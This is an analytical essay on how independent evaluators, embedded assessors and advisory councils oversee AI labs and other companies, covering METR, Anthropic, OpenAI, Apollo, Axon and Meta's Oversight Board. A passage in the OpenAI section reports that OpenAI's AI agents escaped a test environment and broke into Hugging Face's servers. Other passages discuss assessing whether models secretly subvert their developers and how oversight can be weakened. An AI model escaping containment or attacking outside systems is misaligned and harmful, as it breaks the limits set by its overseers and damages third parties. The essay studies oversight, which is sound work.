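METR does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It is funded by foundations, individual donors, pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. METR therefore avoids the problem that corrupted the Gujarat audits, where auditors were paid by the companies they audited. Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic, does not avoid this problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

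The ban on donations described on METR's website covers employees and doesn't mention investors. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a donor could easily own some. But a foundation with a small holding has far less reason to want a lenient report than a company paying for an inspection of its own factory.

METR accepts free tokens, the units of text that labs charge for when people use their models. It describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. They probably matter less to METR than they would to a poorer organisation, because METR could now afford to buy many of them. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model or a lab's internal records, which only the lab can provide.

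Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the lab it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard much better than the operational part, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation for every review that uses the company's private evidence. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, took place because an Anthropic employee proposed it.

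METR could survive losing access to Anthropic, because it has also run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The harder problem is that those companies can watch how METR treats Anthropic before deciding how much to show METR.

METR has disclosed social ties to lab employees, some of whom work at the same research centre, Constellation. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would usually have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

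METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. A disclosure gives readers a reason to be cautious but doesn't indicate how cautious. It is most useful when it covers the people who worked on a particular assessment, because someone's close friendship matters much less if they worked on something else.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to the effective altruism movement. Such ties could bias an evaluator in either direction, making it gentler with friends at a lab or quicker to see the dangers that the movement worries about.

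### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access. He compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October that the arrangement had begun.

Anthropic gave the six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own findings and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

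Anthropic says it can't publish all the evidence about its models' safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Outside evaluators therefore read the evidence and publish their conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, so the value of the review depends on the evaluator's independence and skill.

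The terms are close to those Charnock and colleagues recommend, which give the lab a narrow right to redact and the evaluator editorial control, so that the lab can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They also recommend that a lab explain any refusal to share information and publish its plans for acting on the evaluator's advice. Publishing those plans would help outsiders see whether an assessment had changed anything.

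METR is small for this job. Its website lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership, so six people would be about a quarter of them. METR could rotate the six to limit familiarity, but after three complete changes almost all of its technical staff would have served. Each new group would also need time to learn Anthropic's systems, which change much faster than a nuclear plant does.

Access also achieves little if nobody knows what to test. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science. A repeatable test would let a second team check the first team's work, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

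### An assessment with most of the evidence missing

The redaction right soon had a large effect. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

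METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. Some of the supporting numbers are public. For example, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

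The public can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

The table compares the rules for this assessment with those for the May report:

| | Four-company report, May 2026 | Anthropic assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's power to stop publication | No veto, but could withdraw silently | No veto |
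| What the company could redact | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
| What METR could tell readers | Noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

The rules on disclosure had improved. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Anthropic's right to redact was as broad as before. It was also broader than Anthropic's October announcement of new terms implied, perhaps because METR had started this assessment in August.

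Anthropic's reason is plausible. If it has found ways to double its pace of research, describing them in detail would help its rivals do the same, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic. But a lab could give the same reason for redacting almost any informative evidence about how it speeds up its research, so the reason doesn't help an outsider tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient.

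METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as its summary, and judgment is where friendship or the fear of losing access could have the most influence. State and federal bank examiners likewise disagreed most where they had the most discretion.

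Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised a related concern in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wanted the evidence to be public so that people could develop standards from it. Six weeks later, METR published a conclusion based largely on evidence it couldn't make public.

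Readers still trusted METR's account. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the redactions but accepted the central estimate, which was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) He wrote that the report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

A second evaluator could read the full text in confidence and say publicly whether it agreed with METR. This would check METR's judgment without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals. But each additional reader adds a risk of leaks, and METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes that attackers got no sensitive information in either incident.

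### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's reviews contain a good deal of evidence against capture. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. Besides the public text, METR drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version of a report.

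In October METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended goals. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought less of the company's monitoring than outsiders would from the public evidence.

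The November criticism shows most clearly what access can achieve. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

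In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR was able to make a stronger case for this than anyone who had only the public report.

A captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish any of this. The finding about research speed is somewhat weaker evidence of independence than the others, because it didn't clearly hurt Anthropic. Amodei had already named the acceleration as his first concern, and Anthropic, two weeks away from selling shares to the public, might not have minded an outsider confirming that its products were improving twice as fast as before. The October criticism is harder to explain that way.

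In its assessments of October 2025, October 2026 and November 2026, METR criticised parts of Anthropic's argument but agreed with its main conclusion, that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would also have agreed if the risk really was low. But in October 2026 METR agreed mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will become weaker as the models improve. METR has not yet had to tell the public that a model Anthropic wants to keep using is too dangerous, at the risk of losing the access it needed to reach that conclusion.

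### Gyges's objection

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. Gyges objected that METR had close ties to Anthropic, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges praised METR's candour and aimed much of the argument at Amodei's comparison with banking. Gyges thought that presenting METR as equivalent to a bank supervisor was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight.

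The comparison with banking exaggerates METR's position, because METR has none of a bank examiner's legal powers and the October terms don't provide them. METR's early statements about its role were much closer to Gyges's view than to Amodei's.

The complaint about staff numbers is partly right, because six people can't follow everything that happens inside a company like Anthropic. But a small team can do useful work if it chooses a narrow question and the lab answers honestly. The November assessment took only about 28 person-weeks, and it showed that the public had received a more reassuring account than the one in the private report.

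Gyges's suspicion about motives is the hardest part to support. It would need evidence that METR's presence had displaced something stronger, such as a law requiring inspections. METR also has some leverage despite its lack of legal authority. Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly and cited it as a way to show that it keeps its commitments, so ending it after a critical report would attract attention. In the four-company pilot, a company could leave without anyone noticing. But Anthropic could still hinder METR's work less visibly, for example by answering questions slowly or giving it fewer documents. METR would then have to decide whether to complain publicly, and its report in May showed how the need for good relations can affect such decisions.

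## OpenAI's outside assessors and three dismissed safety researchers

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In November 2026 it agreed to let four groups, including METR, work inside the company. A month earlier it had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's contact there.

### FrontierMath

An early dispute concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models, which the nonprofit research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI said that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, because its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier. In January 2025 it emerged that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't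 known about the funding either.

OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train models on them. There's no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders couldn't check.

Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. It promised to disclose industry funding and data access in future, and to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. When Epoch tested the released o3 itself in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different set of problems, so its higher figure wasn't necessarily false. But a customer who read only the December announcement would have expected a stronger product.

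### Contracts with a right of approval

OpenAI's safety testers also worked under restrictive contracts, which the company excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. They had to keep the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself confidential, so they could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to.

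OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, both published reports after such reviews. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results. That rules out paying for favourable results, but testers may still hope for repeat business, which made auditors lenient in Gujarat.

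OpenAI handled one review more openly. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outsiders to criticise its method for estimating how dangerous a modified version could become. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now got days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. A former METR researcher said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", and thought this led to both short deadlines and limited access.

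### Six days on site

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the work and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in late August.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

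These limits affected some questions more than others. Outside investigators can learn a lot about what agents did from records of their actions and reasoning. But if they can't rerun the model, they can't easily test whether it would do the same thing in slightly different circumstances. If they can't inspect the infrastructure, they have to rely on OpenAI's staff to explain which safeguards failed. One of those staff was Tomek Korbak, the investigators' technical contact.

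### The pledge and the four pilots

On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to host outside evaluators, Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI as well. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

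OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside them. The table lists the main terms, with a dash for any that are unconfirmed.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
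| Length | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models and their raw reasoning; test transcripts; safety documents | Model internals |
| Payment | – | No money, under METR's own policy | No money; OpenAI covers computing costs | – |
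| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that one training run, and it also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.

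OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but it gives the company time to release a product before customers read the criticism. How long these delays last is unconfirmed, as is whether OpenAI can end an agreement early. It may not need to, because a six-week pilot ends by itself and OpenAI can then decide whether to invite the assessor back.

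Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, which lets it screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

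The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger restriction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal models, and a lab's newest systems are usually internal for some time before release. If Transluce finds a serious problem in one, it can't tell the public, but it can tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will get the unredacted report. The public would then depend on the committee to act, and most of OpenAI's directors joined under the chief executive they oversee.

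NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who thought only two of the four assessors could talk to employees and noted that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected its relationships with the assessors to deepen. One of its managers said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

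Both descriptions can be accurate, since an assessor can see very sensitive material about a narrow subject. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible partners but had not met Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, made under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's.

### Apollo complains

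Apollo planned to send six people to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests did not provoke subversion, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo could give at best a partial answer to the first question. It could hardly say whether models had misbehaved in internal use without seeing how OpenAI's staff use them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo.

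Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke's statement mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that talks were continuing. OpenAI may have planned to offer more access later, since its announcement divided the work into two stages and listed access only for the first. But the first-stage list already included monitoring systems, flagged behaviours and several kinds of training records, which is more than Meinke described.

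The dispute is evidence that OpenAI has not captured Apollo. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo could complain because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits of its work. Those limits were confidential under OpenAI's older contracts.

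Speaking up may still hurt an assessor. Chen said OpenAI was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making", and the other three assessors could read that too. They will learn that complaining in public works if OpenAI now widens Apollo's access, but they may learn the opposite if it doesn't renew the pilot.

### The October dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not say which information they had mishandled.

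The three gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' behaviour possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

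These accounts conflict more about motive than about what happened. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it a document that company policy forbids sharing, and that document may be what the evaluator needs. The public evidence doesn't establish retaliation. To judge the case, an outsider would have to know what Korbak passed on, whether METR had permission to see it, and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in detail, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct.

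The timing is also inconclusive. METR had published its report about six weeks earlier, so the dismissals could not have prevented its publication. OpenAI could still have been angry about the report, or its investigation may simply have taken that long.

### How an evaluator loses its sources

The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach. An employee who knows only that a colleague was dismissed over communication with METR can't tell which messages are safe to send, and the easiest response is to send fewer.

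This could leave METR knowing much less about what to look for without making it any less independent. It would still take no money from OpenAI and hold no shares in it, and its staff could be just as willing to criticise the company, so a conflict-of-interest check would find nothing new.

Suppose an evaluator can request ten of a lab's 200 internal documents, and only one of the 200 describes a serious problem. An evaluator choosing at random has a 5 percent chance of getting that document. An employee who says "ask for the monitoring review from June" raises the chance to nearly 100 percent. The employee doesn't have to leak the review, because the evaluator can request it through the proper channel. Von Arx similarly told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

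The November agreements could make such hints rarer. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI employees whom the company has not approved in advance may still approach the assessors, but Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about their own manager would have good reason to keep quiet. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but this helps only if they already know whom to ask for.

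Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and because the list of approved employees is short, OpenAI may be able to guess who said it.

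OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation, gives employees an anonymous hotline, and affirms their right to report to government agencies, such as the securities regulator and California's attorney general. METR and Apollo are not government agencies, so an employee might reasonably wonder whether the same protection covers talking to them. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing what employees may tell an assessor without asking first. Assessors could also report how many employees approached them unprompted. A fall in that number after October would be some evidence of the chilling effect the three researchers described.

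### Four assessors instead of one

Hiring four assessors gives OpenAI's critics some protection, because if one assessor is lenient or makes a mistake, another may notice the problem. Outsiders can also compare the assessors' terms, which makes it easier to see when a lab treats one of them badly.

Dividing the work removes part of this benefit. Suppose four assessors would catch a problem in an area they examined with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose one of four areas contains 70 percent of the problems, and the other three contain 10 percent each.

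| Arrangement | Chance of catching a problem |
|---|---|
| All four examine every area | 0.99 |
| One area each, assigned by lottery | 0.60 |
| One area each, strictest assessor in the riskiest area | 0.78 |
| One area each, most lenient assessor in the riskiest area | 0.42 |

The first figure holds only if the assessors make unrelated mistakes, but in practice they use similar methods and would miss some of the same things. Even so, a lab that divides the work can weaken its oversight a good deal by giving the strict assessors the safer questions, while still keeping them and praising them in public.

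OpenAI's division falls somewhere between these cases. METR and Apollo both look for misaligned behaviour in training, and Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests overlaps with Apollo's question of whether strong tests provoke subversion. But the assessors may be looking at different models and records, so agreement between them would be less informative than a back-check. OpenAI would come closer to a back-check if it gave two assessors the same evidence and had each publish before seeing the other's conclusions.

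Having four assessors also gives each one less bargaining power, unless they agree on minimum terms and refuse to work below them. If METR threatened to leave over poor access, OpenAI could point to the three that remained. OpenAI depends less on any one group's approval and can wait to see which is the easiest to work with.

There's little sign that OpenAI chose its first four assessors for leniency. METR and Apollo had both found problems in OpenAI's models before, and OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it used both to test o3. Goodfire is the least like an overseer. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement closely resembled contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests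 that Goodfire values its independence, but as a possible acquisition it has had a financial tie to OpenAI that a nonprofit such as Transluce doesn't have.

OpenAI's first renewals will be better evidence of whether it favours easy assessors than its first choices were, because it will then know how each assessor behaves. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. If Apollo gets a similar offer after its complaint, the worry about favouritism will look weaker. If OpenAI keeps only the assessors who stayed quiet, it could have good reasons, such as the quality of their work, but outsiders would need to see those reasons to rule out favouritism.

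## Advisory councils at Google, Axon, OpenAI and Meta

An advisory council usually has much less to rely on than an evaluator working inside a lab, which at least has an agreement that sets out what it may see. The company chooses the council's members, decides which questions to ask them, can ignore their answers and can close the council whenever it likes. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition covers informal panels as well as Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on individual posts.

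The table compares five such bodies, with a dash for anything unconfirmed.

| Body | Who chose the members | Members' pay | Publishing | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI ethics council | Google | – | Google planned a summary of discussions | Dissolved after nine days in 2019 |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind | None | Annual reports | Lost their role when the unit moved into Google |
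| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon | – | Public reports | Nine of 12 members resigned in 2022 |
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | – | – | Down from eight members to six by June 2026 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the first co-chairs, at the start | From a trust that Meta funds | Decisions, recommendations and reports | Has funding through 2028 |

### Two panels that Google closed

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on questions about AI, such as facial recognition. It picked eight people, mostly academics, and planned four meetings that year. One member, Kay Coles James, led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. Google dissolved the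 council on 4 April, before it met.

Google's council collapsed over its membership before it gave any advice, so Google never had the chance to ignore its advice or win over its members. Google had chosen every member itself, so when its staff objected, it couldn't point to a neutral selection process.

DeepMind Health's panel lasted longer. DeepMind, an AI company Google bought in 2014, made Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of kidney injury. In 2016 it appointed nine unpaid reviewers, including the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. They could examine DeepMind Health's work, commission their own outside checks and publish what they found.

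In its 2018 report, DeepMind Health's review panel questioned how far the company could insulate itself from Google's parent company, Alphabet. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel lost its role. DeepMind said the panel had suited a British unit but was unlikely to suit a global one. There is no evidence that the panel's criticism led to this, but the reorganisation removed the panel just as its question about independence from Alphabet became urgent.

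### Axon's armed drones

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018 but could reject its advice. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being.

In 2022 Axon consulted its advisory board about a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. Soon afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by publicly proposing Taser drones for schools, a much larger plan than the one the board had rejected, even though members had urged the company not to announce it.

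Nine of the 12 members resigned. Within days of the announcement, Smith paused the project and, in the same statement, said he regretted their departure. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but it's hard to say how much, because many other people had also attacked the plan.

Axon then created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, whose members include academics and community leaders. The new council also only advises, so Axon can still announce a product its advisers oppose, which is the problem that led to the resignations.

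Axon's decision on facial recognition lasted about three years longer than the board. In December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces on a watch list. Axon called the test early research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told the Associated Press he worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

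### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The members study subjects such as mental health, child development and how people use technology. OpenAI had already consulted some of them informally about parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI says they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that their teenager might be in distress.

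OpenAI had written in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise on "product, research, and policy decisions" but that OpenAI would remain accountable for its choices. Neither announcement gives the council a right to see a product before launch or to publish its advice.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, without warning his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He also suggested that this would increase growth and revenue. The council might have been expected to consider the question. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reports that Altman defended the decision when people criticised it.

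In January 2026 the council objected unanimously. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the council's main concerns were that users might become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly gain access. One member cited people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". At one point, OpenAI's age checks mistook about 12 percent of underage users for adults.

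OpenAI kept working on the feature. In early March it postponed the launch indefinitely, saying it wanted to focus on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed. It said adult mode was still coming. Later that month it shelved the plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

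OpenAI acted against the council's advice for about two months by continuing to develop a feature that all eight members had warned against, but it shelved the feature without launching it. The council deserves some credit, though perhaps not much. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive, and that the feature would not have contributed much to OpenAI's business. A more profitable feature would have been a harder test of whether OpenAI follows the council's advice.

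The council has since shrunk. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*, mentions a member from Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic. By June 2026 OpenAI listed six people on its page, none from that clinic, and gave no reason there for the change. Members may have left for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time.

### Meta's Oversight Board

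Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the board chose its first cases in 2020. Facebook picked the first four co-chairs, who then helped it select the other members. The board now has 21 members, who serve fixed three-year terms. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and Meta can also refer cases.

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts. It can reject the board's recommendations about rules and systems, but must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In a September 2026 ruling, the board ordered Facebook to take down faked videos of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

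The Oversight Board's binding power covers very little of what Meta does. In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Its influence on the other cases depends on whether Meta adopts its recommendations.

The annual report gives a headline figure of 74 percent for recommendations that Meta had implemented, was working on or said it already followed. The detailed counts, from August 2025, are less impressive:

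| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta implemented it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta partly implemented it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

Outsiders could therefore confirm full or partial implementation for about a third of the recommendations. Yet the Oversight Board wrote in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025) that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. (The first four rows add up to 77 percent, slightly more than this headline figure.) That counts work in progress and unproven claims as completed work. An overseer that wants to show its own worth has a reason to exaggerate the company's compliance, even if it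 is otherwise a tough critic.

Meta's figures are even more favorable. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, Meta counts 326 recommendations up to the end of 2025 and says it has committed to implementing, or to "exploring the feasibility" of implementing, 80 percent of them. But exploring feasibility commits a company to almost nothing. Of the 89 recommendations that Meta tracks in an appendix for the second half of 2025, it lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as "long term", and says two will get no further updates.

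Some recommendations did change what people could post. Meta used to remove many posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The word caused more removals than any other. The board's data team found 19.5 percent more daily posts containing the word after Meta relaxed the rule, counting only posts with over 50,000 views. The comparison had no control group and covered different months, so news events may have caused some of the increase.

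### The trust and its next payment

Because the board's trust is irrevocable, Meta can't take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a decision, and fixed terms make it harder to remove a critic. The other councils had much weaker protection. But at $30 million a year, the original $130 million lasts a little over four years, so the board has needed more money from Meta several times.

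Meta's 2024 top-up of the Oversight Board's funding was meant to last through 2027. The board's annual report describes a contribution of $30 million, while Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) describes at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 Meta promised enough for the board to continue through 2028, but neither side disclosed the amount. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, board co-chair Carozza thanked Meta for its leadership and said the company would keep referring difficult cases.

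Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might then stop funding it. Staff expected more layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. Meta was cutting costs at the time to pay for AI infrastructure, so the funding cuts may not have been a punishment. In March, Turner (2026) had praised the board on Meta's behalf in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* as "an industry-leading model of independent oversight".

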